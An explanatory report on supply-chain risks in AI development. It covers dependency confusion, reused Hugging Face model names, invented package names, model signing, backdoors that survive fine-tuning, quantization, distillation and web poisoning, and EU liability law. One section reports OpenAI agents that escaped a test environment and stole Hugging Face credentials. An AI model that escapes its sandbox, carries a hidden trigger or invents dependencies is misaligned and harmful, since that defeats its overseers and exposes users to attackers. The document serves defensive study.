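PyTorch's developers publish a test build every night for people who want to try new features early. In December 2022, the Linux build needed the torchtriton package, which helps PyTorch produce fast code for GPUs. The developers distributed torchtriton from their own server and had not registered the name on PyPI, so anyone else could register it there.

When users installed the test build with pip, it looked for packages on both PyTorch's server and PyPI. According to a PyTorch notice on December 31, PyPI took precedence when both offered a package of the same name, so pip installed the stranger's copy. The researcher Alex Birsan had publicized this kind of attack, known as dependency confusion, in 2021 after using it against Apple, Microsoft and dozens of other companies.

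Anyone who installed the test build this way between December 25 and 30 may have received the malicious package. It ran only when a program loaded it, which PyTorch does not do by default. It then collected the user's name, the computer's name and its environment variables, settings that often contain keys. It also took login keys for other computers and up to 1,000 files smaller than about 100 kilobytes from the user's home folder. It sent all this out in encrypted DNS queries, the lookups computers use to find internet addresses.

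The person who uploaded the package later said that they had meant no harm and had deleted the data. Wiz's *Malicious PyTorch dependency 'torchtriton' on PyPI* points out that nobody had verified these claims and advises victims to replace their keys anyway.

PyTorch's developers learned of the package on the afternoon of December 30. They withdrew the test builds that depended on it, renamed the dependency pytorch-triton and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat. Stable releases were not affected. A lockfile with hashes would have rejected the substituted file, but it would have defeated the purpose of a build that changes every night.

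### Reused model names

A model's name on Hugging Face consists of its owner's name and a name for the model. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, September 2025), a study for Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, showed that when an owner deletes an account, anyone can register the owner's name again and upload a model under the old name.

Suppose the online shop sorts its return requests with a model called ParcelAI/returns, from an invented company. ParcelAI might close its account, or a larger company might buy it, move the model to its own account and then delete the old one:

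| | ParcelAI deletes its account | ParcelAI transfers the model, then deletes its account |
|---|---|---|
| Request for the old name | Fails with an error | Hugging Face redirects it to the new owner's copy |
| What the shop notices | Its program stops working | Nothing |
| After a stranger registers "ParcelAI" and uploads a model called "returns" | The shop gets the stranger's model | The shop gets the stranger's model |

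The transfer is more dangerous because the shop has no reason to check the name. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name so that existing products keep working, but the redirection ends when a new model takes that name.

Saraf and Balassiano found models without owners in the catalogs of two large cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. In each case they registered an abandoned name, uploaded a model containing code that gave them remote access, and deployed it from the catalog. On Vertex AI they got into a container with limited reach, and on Azure they obtained the permissions of the machine that ran the model. Google had marked the models in its catalog as verified for use there, so a cautious customer would have had little reason to doubt them. Kaggle, Google's data science site, also listed several models with reusable names. They also found thousands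 of vulnerable projects on GitHub, including well-known ones.

Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans its catalog every day and blocks models whose owners have disappeared. This leaves a gap of up to a day, and a scan that only checks for missing owners could miss a name that someone has already re-registered. Saraf and Balassiano also reported the problem to Microsoft and Hugging Face but describe no similar change at either company. They wrote that the problem was complex to solve and that the risk still existed.

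Package registries have dealt with this problem for longer than model hubs. In Hackread's *Model Namespace Reuse Flaw Hijacks AI Models on Google and Microsoft Platforms*, Garrett Calpouzos of the security company Sonatype calls the reuse of model names an old attack on code repositories "by another name" and says that some platforms block it with placeholder packages. A hub could similarly retire the name of any model that people have used. This would cause little inconvenience, since few newcomers need the exact name of a former owner.

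Applications hosted on Hugging Face have a related weakness. Their web addresses join the owner's name and the application's name with a hyphen, so the applications shoe-shop/returns and shoe/shop-returns would have the same address. Once the first is deleted, an attacker can claim its address without registering its owner's name. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) counted 5,069 deleted applications in 30 days and found nine outside websites that still displayed a deleted application whose address an attacker could take over. The researchers consider nine a minimum.

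### Names that AI assistants invent

An attacker can also register a name that never had an owner. AI coding assistants sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, and a developer who follows the advice installs whatever someone has since published under that name. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with coining the term "slopsquatting" for this.

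The newest measurement, published in November 2026, is *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026). It gave about 40,000 programming tasks to each of five models and checked the package names in their answers against PyPI and npm. Between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the mentions referred to packages that did not exist. An earlier study of models from 2023 and 2024 had found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The rate for DeepSeek V3.2, the one open model in the new study, was 4.8%, so the large gap between the two groups has disappeared, at least among leading models.

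All five models invented 104 of the same package names. An attacker who registered one of these could reach customers of four AI companies, though the registries block some of the names. About half of the 104 differ from a real package's name by one character.

Few invented names find an owner. Of 2,282 such names, somebody registered 25 within about six months, and at least one of these packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect the files of most of the others, and some may belong to researchers who wanted to keep attackers away. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented at least one name in 2.75% of its answers. If the registered names come up as often as the rest, then

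0.0275 × 25/2,282 ≈ 0.0003

or about one answer in 3,300 contains an invented name that somebody registers within six months. This is a small risk for one developer but not for a company whose assistants answer thousands of requests a day.

Churilov's list of shared names became public by accident the day after he sent it to PyPI and Socket, and stayed public for six months. Attackers do not seem to have used it, since the published names were registered no more often than the others. But the groups were small, so the comparison could only have detected a rise in the registration rate from 1% to at least about 10.5%.

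The rates have other limits. The models may have seen the tasks in training, since the tasks came from the earlier study. Newer models may do better than those Churilov tested in April 2026, as may coding agents that look up a package before recommending it. Churilov also lowered his first published rates by about a fifth, partly because he had counted correct code as wrong, such as Python code that loads the real package PyYAML under the name yaml.

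The rates also exclude packages that already existed when the model named them, even if a squatter had created them. *Names Can Hurt* (2026), which tested small models that run on a developer's own computer, counts these packages and finds that they make up half of the invented names. An assistant that checks only whether a package exists would approve all of them.

### Exact revisions and local copies

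Saraf and Balassiano recommend requesting a model by an exact revision as well as by name. The revision's hash depends on the model's files, so a stranger who takes over ParcelAI's name cannot reproduce the hash with different files. The shop's request then fails, which alerts its developers to the change. Programs often load a model and its tokenizer with separate commands, and each command needs the revision.

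*Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) classifies leaving out the model version as a coding fault, and it is a common one. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 401 open-source projects that use pretrained models and found limited version control. The projects scattered model names across code, settings and documentation, so a team can easily fix one mention and miss another.

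Old names also stay in use for a long time. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) compared successive releases of 323 projects. The projects changed their models in 406 of 2,814 cases (14%), about a third as often as they changed their libraries, and developers tended to add models without removing old ones. This gives owners more time to close their accounts while programs still use the old names.

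Pinning an exact revision does not help if the model has disappeared. A company can avoid this by keeping a copy on its own servers, which also protects it from later changes on the hub. It has to scan the model first, because copying a malicious model does not make it safe, and it has to watch for corrections that the model's maker publishes later.

### Signed models

A signature lets users check a model without trusting the place they downloaded it from. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, presented a common format for such signatures, developed under the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). It works as follows:

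1. The model's maker runs a tool that computes a hash of every file in the model's folder.
2. The tool signs the list of hashes, and the maker publishes the signature with the model.
3. The user downloads the model, computes the hashes again and compares them with the signed list.
4. The user checks that the signature belongs to the expected maker.

A signature protects against reused names only if the user checks who made it. The stranger who took over the ParcelAI name can also sign the replacement model with a valid signature, but it will identify the stranger. The checking command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore requires the user to state whose signature to expect.

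In 2026, more companies sign models than check signatures. NVIDIA signs every version of the models in its NGC catalog. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that users still have to set up the signature check themselves when they download a model, although Red Hat supplies a tool that checks the signature before the model starts.

OpenSSF has also worked with Kaggle to test a system that signs models automatically during upload. This is convenient for authors, but the signature shows only that the files have not changed since the upload. If an intruder uploaded a model from the author's account, it would be signed too. A signature the author makes right after training, with a key the hub does not hold, is better evidence that the model came from the author.

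The signature also has to cover the whole folder. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that publishers often sign only some files, such as the weights, so an attacker can still change the prompt template or the settings. Signing every file would have stopped the attack the paper describes, but this practice is rare on open hubs.

Many people run smaller, quantized copies, usually made by third parties, instead of the signed files. The original maker's signature does not cover these copies, and a third party's signature does not show that its copy is faithful. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (October 2026), Liu and Tsai investigated whether an outsider could verify such copies by repeating the quantization. They examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories in GGUF, a popular format for running models on one's own computer. None recorded all the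 information needed, because none described the compiler and processor settings.

For four of the repositories, the published information alone was not enough to recreate any of the main 4-bit files, but Liu and Tsai got 7 of 8 files to match exactly after supplying two missing details. One was the precision used for each part of the model, which mattered for some models. The other was a compiler setting that determines whether the processor rounds a product before adding it to another number. With one choice of this setting, every platform they tested produced the same file, with almost no loss of quality. If publishers adopted that choice and recorded their other inputs, users could check a quantized copy much as Debian's users can check a package, although a faithful copy of a malicious model would still pass.

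### The break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026

A developer who requests an exact revision still relies on Hugging Face to send the right files. Between July 9 and 13, 2026, AI agents broke into the company's internal systems and stole credentials. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI later identified the agents as its own models, which had escaped from a test environment.

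Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) reports that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications. It makes a stronger claim about the company's own software, which it describes as "verified clean". The first claim is weaker because it depends on how much the investigators could see.

Hugging Face's later technical report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reconstructs about 17,600 of the agents' actions. It concludes that they accessed five customer datasets and that no other customer-facing models, datasets, applications or packages were affected. Dubach (2026) adds that the datasets appeared related to benchmark material, which suggests that the agents were not trying to alter models. He also cautions that they reached some of the company's source code repositories.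 No unauthorized software change reached users, but that does not prove that the agents could not have made one.

It is therefore unlikely that anyone received an altered model. A developer who saved a model before July 9 can check it by downloading the same revision again and comparing the hashes. Someone who first downloaded the model after the break-in has no earlier copy to compare, and needs a signature or list of hashes that the model's maker published somewhere other than Hugging Face.

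## Hidden flaws in weights: what a fine-tuned model inherits

A model's weights can be flawed even if its file is safe to open, carries a valid signature and matches its maker's published hash. If the online shop downloads such a model and fine-tunes it on old customer conversations, the chatbot starts with everything the original model learned, including flaws its maker hid or never noticed. Fine-tuning removes some of these flaws but leaves others almost intact.

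### Road signs, 2017

In the founding experiment, reported in *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to tell US stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs apart. In some training images, they added a small picture to the sign, such as a yellow square the size of a Post-it note, and gave the image a wrong label. The network learned to read ordinary signs normally and to misread signs with the square. One version mistook about 90% of stop signs with the square for speed-limit signs. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

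They then played an unsuspecting user who downloads the US network to recognize Swedish signs. The early layers of an image network detect edges, colors and shapes, and the last layers use these to choose a category. The user kept the early layers and retrained the last ones on clean Swedish images, a common way to save time. For comparison, the researchers did the same with an honest US network:

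| Swedish network made from | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |

The trigger lowered the clean network's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and the backdoored network's by 13.3. Ordinary testing could not reveal this, because none of the test images contained the trigger. A user who compared the two networks on ordinary signs would have chosen the backdoored one, because it scored higher.

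The backdoor survived because the user had kept the early layers, where some neurons responded only to the trigger. It was much weaker than before, though. A US network trained to misread every kind of sign with the square got only 1.3% of them right. The 25% drop in accuracy in the paper's summary comes from a strengthened version, which got 45.1% of the triggered Swedish signs right. That version also did worse on ordinary signs (68.3%), and a stronger backdoor pushed this figure even lower, so a careful user might have noticed.

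### Fine-tuning a language model

Developers who fine-tune a language model often change weights in every layer, which leaves a backdoor fewer places to survive. Cui, Han and colleagues tested whether backdoors survive such fine-tuning in three small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025). Their backdoors made a model refuse to answer when a trigger appeared. The researchers fine-tuned each model on clean examples of the task they had poisoned, then on programming and math problems.

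Before fine-tuning, a simple trigger like the one in BadNets worked on 46% and 87% of inputs in the two larger models, but after the first round it worked on only 0% and 4%. A backdoor written directly into the weights worked only about half the time in these models, but fine-tuning hardly affected it. A trigger designed to survive fine-tuning still worked on 99 to 100% of inputs after both rounds in all three models.

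Developers often mix examples of an old task into later training so that the model does not forget it. When the researchers left these examples out, even the durable backdoor's success rate fell to 67%, but the model's accuracy on the old task also fell, from 88% to 81%. Because the backdoor was tied to that task, including the examples to preserve the model's skill also preserved the backdoor.

*MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports a result between these extremes. The length of the input triggers the backdoor, which makes the model reveal its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of the articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a clean model with the same fine-tuning, so its accuracy did not reveal the backdoor.

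### Merging and compression

Merging combines the weights of several models into one without further training, for example by averaging them. Suppose a backdoor raised one weight by 0.10. Averaging the model with a clean one from the same family shrinks the increase to 0.05, and the backdoor may become too weak to change the answer. *BadJudge* (2025) treats merging as a defense for this reason.

Merging a model with others does not reliably remove a backdoor. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) summarizes earlier attacks that were designed to survive merging and did. Other backdoors stay dormant until someone merges the model. In *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning such a model before the merge activated the backdoor instead of removing it. Cleaning the model after the merge helped with two merging methods, but with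 a third, called TIES merging, the attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, does little against an ordinary backdoor. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) found that one such backdoor kept working almost 100% of the time at every precision tested. It also describes backdoors that become active only after quantization. These are possible because quantization rounds the weights. Rounded to one decimal place, for example, 0.17 and 0.23 both become 0.2. A model that behaves well can therefore have the same quantized version as one that behaves badly.

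*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates such backdoors in two models that translate military messages from English into Ukrainian. In tests at full precision, neither model confused the terms for friend and enemy. After quantization to 4 bits, one model swapped 85% of these terms and the other 82%.

An attacker has to guess which quantization method the user will choose. When the researchers prepared the backdoors for an 8-bit method and then quantized the models with three 4-bit methods instead, the success rate in one model fell from 86% to between 5 and 7%. In the other model it fell from 84% to 46% with one method and to 5% with the other two. The attack also reduced translation quality somewhat, which a strict test might detect. The messages were artificial, so the results show that such an attack is possible but not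 how common it is. They give the shop good reason to test the quantized model it will run as well as the original.

### Distillation

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The student does not receive the teacher's weights, so a flaw can reach it only through the teacher's answers. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) distilled models with six known backdoors and found that none worked more than 6% of the time in the students. The trigger words hardly ever appeared in the training questions, so the teachers almost never showed the hidden behavior. A backdoor designed to survive distillation worked about 60% of the time.

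A student can learn from the text the teacher writes or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared the two. Their teachers refused to answer in 99 to 100% of cases when the trigger appeared. The students trained on the teachers' responses to ordinary instructions and never saw an example of the backdoor. They refused this often when the trigger appeared:

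| Student | Trained on the teacher's text | Trained on the teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 0.0% | 56.5% |

The teacher's written text shows only the tokens it chose, while its token probabilities can also show that a word from the trigger makes a refusal slightly more likely, even when the teacher answers normally. These figures are for the most effective of four triggers, built from common words, so they are close to a worst case.

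A student model can have the same backdoor as its teacher without having inherited it. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained students with and without a teacher on the same prompts, 5% of which contained the trigger. When the trigger was at the end of the prompt, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor from the 150 poisoned examples alone. Only the smallest Qwen student needed the teacher to learn it. An investigator who found the same backdoor in both models might replace the teacher and leave the poisoned data in place.

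### Errors that nobody planted

Distillation can also pass on the effects of accidentally training a model on test questions. AI companies measure their models on public tests, and the questions sometimes end up in training data because they are on the internet. A model trained on them scores higher than its ability warrants.

Mansurov and colleagues deliberately reproduced this mistake. They trained teachers on questions from GPQA, a difficult science test, and then distilled them into students using unrelated instructions. The students never saw a test question, but their average score rose from 26.3% to 31.1%. The rise was the same whether the students learned from the teachers' text or from their probabilities. Even when the text consisted only of number sequences, the average rose to 29.4%.

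The result with ordinary text is more convincing than the one with number sequences. As a check, the researchers also distilled the smallest student from a teacher that had not seen the test questions. Ordinary text from this teacher did not improve the student's score, while ordinary text from the teacher that had seen them added 5.1 points, or ten more correct answers out of 198. With number sequences, the student gained 2.0 points from the teacher that had not seen the questions and 3.5 from the one that had, a difference of three questions that could be chance.

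A shop that chooses a small model for its high score may get a worse chatbot than it expected. The maker of that student model could search the training data for test questions and find none.

Mansurov and colleagues suggest that the inflated scores passed on more easily than the backdoors because training on the test changes the teacher's answers slightly in many places, whereas a backdoor changes them only when the trigger is present. If so, a bias that affects many answers should pass to students more easily than a deliberately hidden flaw. De Muri and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which subtle biases passed from teacher to student, sometimes through seemingly unrelated data.

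*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes named the cat as its favorite animal. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights, so the effect may be less general than it first appeared. According to Mansurov and colleagues, it also requires the teacher and student to share a base model.

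*Backdoor Vectors* (2025) notes that pretrained models can have "inherent triggers", inputs that work like a backdoor although nobody planted one. Finding a trigger therefore does not prove that someone attacked the model.

### What is in the training data

Companies collect training text from the public web, so an attacker could plant a backdoor in a model by publishing poisoned text there, without having access to the model itself. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much poisoned text this would take. The researchers came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models, each with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents taught the models to write gibberish after a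 trigger phrase.

With 250 documents the backdoor worked at every size, and with 100 it did not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up a far smaller share:

420,000 poisoned tokens / 260 billion tokens ≈ 0.00016%

According to Souly and colleagues, large models are easier to poison than small ones. An attacker needs almost the same number of poisoned documents for either, and the makers of large models collect more text, which gives the attacker more places to put those documents. The number may stay almost the same partly because larger models need fewer examples to learn something. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models much harder to poison.

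The researchers chose gibberish, a narrow goal, because they could measure it without any further training. They found the same pattern in a more dangerous case, when they fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. The number of poisoned examples determined how well the attack worked, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

The study did not test whether a backdoor from the web would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant, and it describes earlier findings on this as inconclusive. In a smaller experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean text. Commercial models also have far more than 13 billion weights. The study shows that it may take little text to put a backdoor into a model, but it does not show that anyone could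 control a finished product this way.

Harmful data can also enter training data without an attacker. LAION-5B is a dataset of five billion samples that developers used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in it, about one in every five million samples. LAION, the organization behind the dataset, took it offline, then released a cleaned version in August 2024.

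The cleaned dataset helps anyone who trains a new model, but it does not change the weights of existing ones. Other developers had already built image generators on Stable Diffusion, and Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody could list them all. Without a full list, nobody could warn all their users. Replacing one of these models properly would mean training a new base model on clean data and then repeating the fine-tuning, which only that model's developer could do.

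It is hard to say how much the 1,008 images affected any model. An attack using 250 poisoned documents succeeded, but that result may not apply to the images, because the documents all contained the same unusual pattern and the images did not.

### Clean weights in an altered package

A model can also behave differently even when its weights are unchanged from its maker's release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, published in August 2026, describes an attack on the wrapper, a small program that prepares the model's prompt and formats its answer. The attacker republishes a genuine model with its wrapper and settings file altered. The wrapper changes the model's answers only if a marker hidden in the wrapper matches a value in the settings file. Someone who inspects just one of the two files may find nothing suspicious.

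The researchers tested this attack on fifteen models, using only harmless changes, such as adding a notice or a disclaimer. On the five models in the main test, the change appeared in 91 to 100% of answers. Defenses that scanned the files, filtered the text or checked the signatures of only some files reduced that share to between 68 and 82%. The models answered test questions almost as well as before, with accuracy in one sentiment test falling from 91.3% to 90.8%, so a benchmark would probably not have exposed the attack.

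At the shop, such a wrapper might move one brand of shoes to the top of every recommendation. In tests, this kind of reordering worked in only 17% of cases, largely because many answers contained no list to reorder.

The attack has a practical weakness because the wrapper needs a secret key that is not in the published files, and somebody has to supply it when the program runs. A stranger who uploads a model to Hugging Face cannot do that on the shop's servers. A dishonest contractor could, but would probably have simpler ways to do harm. The wrapper is also ordinary text, so a developer who has the original can compare the two versions line by line.

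### Why a hash is not enough

If an intruder on the maker's servers adds a backdoor during training, the maker hashes and signs the backdoored weights, much as SolarWinds signed its altered software. The shop's download then matches the published hash even though it contains the backdoor.

An outsider cannot expose the backdoor by repeating the training and comparing hashes, because rounding makes the weights depend on the order in which a GPU adds numbers. In a common 32-bit format:

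(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

The first answer is wrong because the format cannot store 100,000,001 and rounds it to 100,000,000. Rounding differences in training are usually much smaller, but they are enough to give every run different weights.

Cesarano and Monperrus mention two possible remedies. An outsider could repeat the training and check whether the new model falls within the range of results the procedure normally produces, or special hardware could certify which training program ran. Neither method yet exists at the scale of the largest training runs.

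Both would also leave gaps. A backdoored model behaves normally without its trigger, so its results could easily fall within the normal range. Certified hardware would make it harder for an intruder to change the training program unnoticed. But if the approved program trains on 250 poisoned web pages, the model will still have a backdoor even though the certificate is accurate.

### Looking for backdoors

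Testing every possible trigger is impractical. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, possible three-token triggers. At a thousand tests a second, trying them all would take more than 30,000 years.

Even a tester who knows the trigger may miss the flaw. Sumit and colleagues found that Gemma teachers responded to a trigger anywhere in the prompt, while their students responded only when it came at the end. A tester who put the trigger in the middle would have wrongly cleared the students. The researchers recommend testing several positions, comparing teacher and student on the same inputs, and training another student without the teacher.

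Some detectors monitor the model's internal activity while it runs. Cui and colleagues tried one on their durable backdoor, and it caught 99% of the inputs that contained the trigger but also flagged 10% of ordinary inputs. If the shop's customers send 10,000 messages a day, about 1,000 would be false alarms. Other detectors look for odd words in the input, which would not help when the trigger is the input's length.

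Inspecting the weights themselves can also reveal backdoors. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent read-only access to the weights of several models that process images and text, and it flagged every backdoored model and none of the clean ones. The result is promising, but the sample was small. All the backdoors were made by directly editing a small share of the weights, and the edited weights stood out from those around them. A backdoor that a model learns during training may be spread more evenly across the weights and be harder to detect.

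*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that some edits remained visible in a comparison with reference weights, but similarly cautions that this does not prove its scanner would detect every attack of this kind. The shop could make such a comparison only if it had a trustworthy copy of the original model. If someone had also fine-tuned the model, the backdoor would be hidden among many legitimate changes.

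### Few known cases

Researchers made all the backdoors in these experiments. The criminals who attacked LiteLLM and TanStack in 2026 sought credentials, which they could use or sell immediately. Someone who plants a backdoor in a model has to wait until a company builds a product on it, hope that the backdoor survives fine-tuning and compression, and then get the trigger into the product's input. A skeptic can reasonably conclude that most attackers will not try to plant backdoors in models.

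A backdoor in the weights is hard to notice, so the small number of known cases is weaker evidence of rarity than it seems. The XZ backdoor slowed logins, and the March malware in LiteLLM froze a computer. A backdoored model can run at its normal speed and contact no unfamiliar server, and its wrong answers look like ordinary mistakes.

Suppose that 50 models in use have backdoors, and that each has a 1% chance of discovery in a given year. The chance that nobody finds any of them that year is

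0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

or 61%. If each had a 50% chance of discovery, the chance of finding none would be less than one in a trillion. A lack of discoveries would therefore be reassuring only if backdoors were easy to find. The numbers are invented, but the detection results so far suggest that the true situation is closer to the 1% case.

For the shop, stolen credentials and unpatched libraries are still more urgent, since few attackers would gain much from a backdoor in a chatbot that answers questions about parcels. The risk is greater for a model that screens images or approves payments, because an attacker can send it a chosen input and profit from a single wrong answer. Accidental flaws need attention in either case, because they can cause errors without an attacker.

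Developers can also limit the damage without finding the flaw. If the shop lets its chatbot issue refunds, a few lines of ordinary code can reject any refund larger than the customer's payment, whatever the model outputs.

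## European law on who answers for a faulty component

When a hidden flaw does harm someone, somebody has to repair the component, warn its other users and pay for the damage. In the European Union, three laws divide these duties:

| Law | What it governs | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Security of software and connected devices | Reporting duties since September 11, 2026; most other duties from December 11, 2027 |
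| AI Act | Documentation and safety of AI models and systems | General-purpose models since August 2, 2025; other parts on later dates |
| Product Liability Directive | Compensation for people harmed by a product | Products that reach the market after December 9, 2026 |

Suppose a small firm in Lyon sells a cooking app. Customers photograph a food label, and the app suggests recipes that suit their allergies. A free library called pantry-scan, maintained by one volunteer, reads the photographs. The recipes come from Basil, an open-weight language model that the firm has fine-tuned. (Both names are invented.) An attacker uses a vulnerability in pantry-scan to delete one customer's photos. Separately, the model recommends a peanut sauce to a customer with a peanut allergy.

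### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) puts most duties on the manufacturer, the company that markets a product under its own name. The manufacturer therefore answers for the security of the whole product, including the code it did not write.

The online shop would probably not count as a manufacturer, because its chatbot is part of a website and not a product it sells. According to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), standalone cloud services generally fall outside the Act. But if the cooking app sent photos to its developer's own server to be read, the Act would also cover that server's software, because the app could not work without it.

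From December 2027, the firm must exercise due diligence when it adds somebody else's component. The Act's preamble suggests one or more of these checks, depending on the risk:

- Has the component's maker shown that it complies with the Act, for example with a CE mark?
- Does the component get regular security updates?
- Do public databases list any vulnerabilities in it?
- Does it pass additional security tests?

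A volunteer's free library will normally have no CE mark. XZ Utils would have passed the second and third checks in early 2024, since it had regular releases and no database yet listed the backdoor. Only the fourth check offers much protection against that kind of attack.

If the firm finds a vulnerability in pantry-scan, it must tell the maintainer, fix the problem in its own app and share any repair it has written. In 2023, OpenAI voluntarily sent a patch to the maintainers of redis-py. The firm must also provide free security updates for at least five years, or for the app's expected life if that is shorter. Where technically feasible, it must release them separately from new features. Customers could then install security updates at once and delay other updates by a few days.

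The Act also bans selling a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, so it may matter whether an attacker can reach a flaw in the finished app. But the Act concerns only cybersecurity, so it could cover a backdoor in Basil but normally not an honest mistake about peanuts.

Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit therefore applies even to a firm with a turnover of €2 million, although authorities must take the firm's size into account. The main duties do not apply to products on the market before December 11, 2027, unless somebody substantially modifies them afterwards.

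### Reporting since September 2026

The reporting duties already apply, and they cover older products too. A manufacturer must report vulnerabilities in its products that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents:

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
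| Final report | 14 days after a repair or workaround is available | One month after the fuller notification |

Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations*, a lawyers' commentary on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, explains that the reporting period starts once a prompt first assessment makes the firm sufficiently certain that somebody is exploiting a flaw in its product. The firm does not need to know the cause yet, so if a customer reports deleted photos, it may have to send the early warning before it has traced the problem to the pantry-scan component.

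The reporting duty covers flaws in third-party components, including in events like the October break-ins to Palo Alto Networks firewalls through PHP. According to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*, a manufacturer does not have to report a flaw that nobody has exploited, but it must report an attacker's takeover of its update channel as a severe incident.

The Act's two starting dates leave a gap until December 2027. The firm must already notify the authorities and affected users if attackers exploit pantry-scan in its app, but the Act does not yet require it to tell the volunteer who maintains the library. The volunteer, who is best placed to fix the library for everyone who uses it, could therefore be among the last to hear about the problem.

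The firm files its report with the French incident response team through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The French team forwards it to its counterparts in other countries where the app is available. Reports of unrepaired flaws could help attackers, so a team can delay forwarding one for security reasons.

The reporting platform opened on the day the reporting duty began. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a web form in English that companies' own software cannot fill in automatically. If a popular library has a flaw, hundreds of manufacturers could therefore have to type nearly the same report by hand. Jones objects in *Cyber resilience reporting* that in many companies the engineers who write the report are also trying to repair the flaw. Jones works for a company that sells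 security software, but the objection seems right for a firm as small as the one in Lyon.

There is still little evidence of how the duty works in practice. After a wave of cyberattacks on November 1 and 2, EU agencies reminded manufacturers of their duty to report, according to WAM's *EU urges action to counter cyberattacks targeting refrigeration systems* (2026). The same notice confirmed December 11, 2027 as the date for the main duties. The Commission's first assessment of the platform is due by September 2028.

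### The AI Act: suppliers and fine-tuners

Under the AI Act, the maker of a general-purpose model, one that can do many tasks, must document its abilities and limits for companies that build on it. Makers of models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. A maker is exempt from this duty if it releases the weights under a free and open-source license and publishes information about the model's architecture and use, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The firm may therefore have to rely on whatever Basil's maker chose to publish.

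Fine-tuning can make the firm a model provider itself. Commission guidelines from July 2025 draw the line at one third of the computing power used to train the original model. For a model of a given size, computing power grows roughly in proportion to the number of training tokens. If Basil's maker used 9 trillion tokens and the firm used 20 million, the firm's share is

20 million / 9 trillion ≈ 0.0002%

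which is far below the line. Even above it, the firm would answer only for its own modification. Computing power is easy to measure, but it is a crude guide to danger. Researchers have put backdoors into models with a few hundred documents, which takes very little of it.

Stricter rules cover high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider of such a system and its suppliers of AI components must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties.

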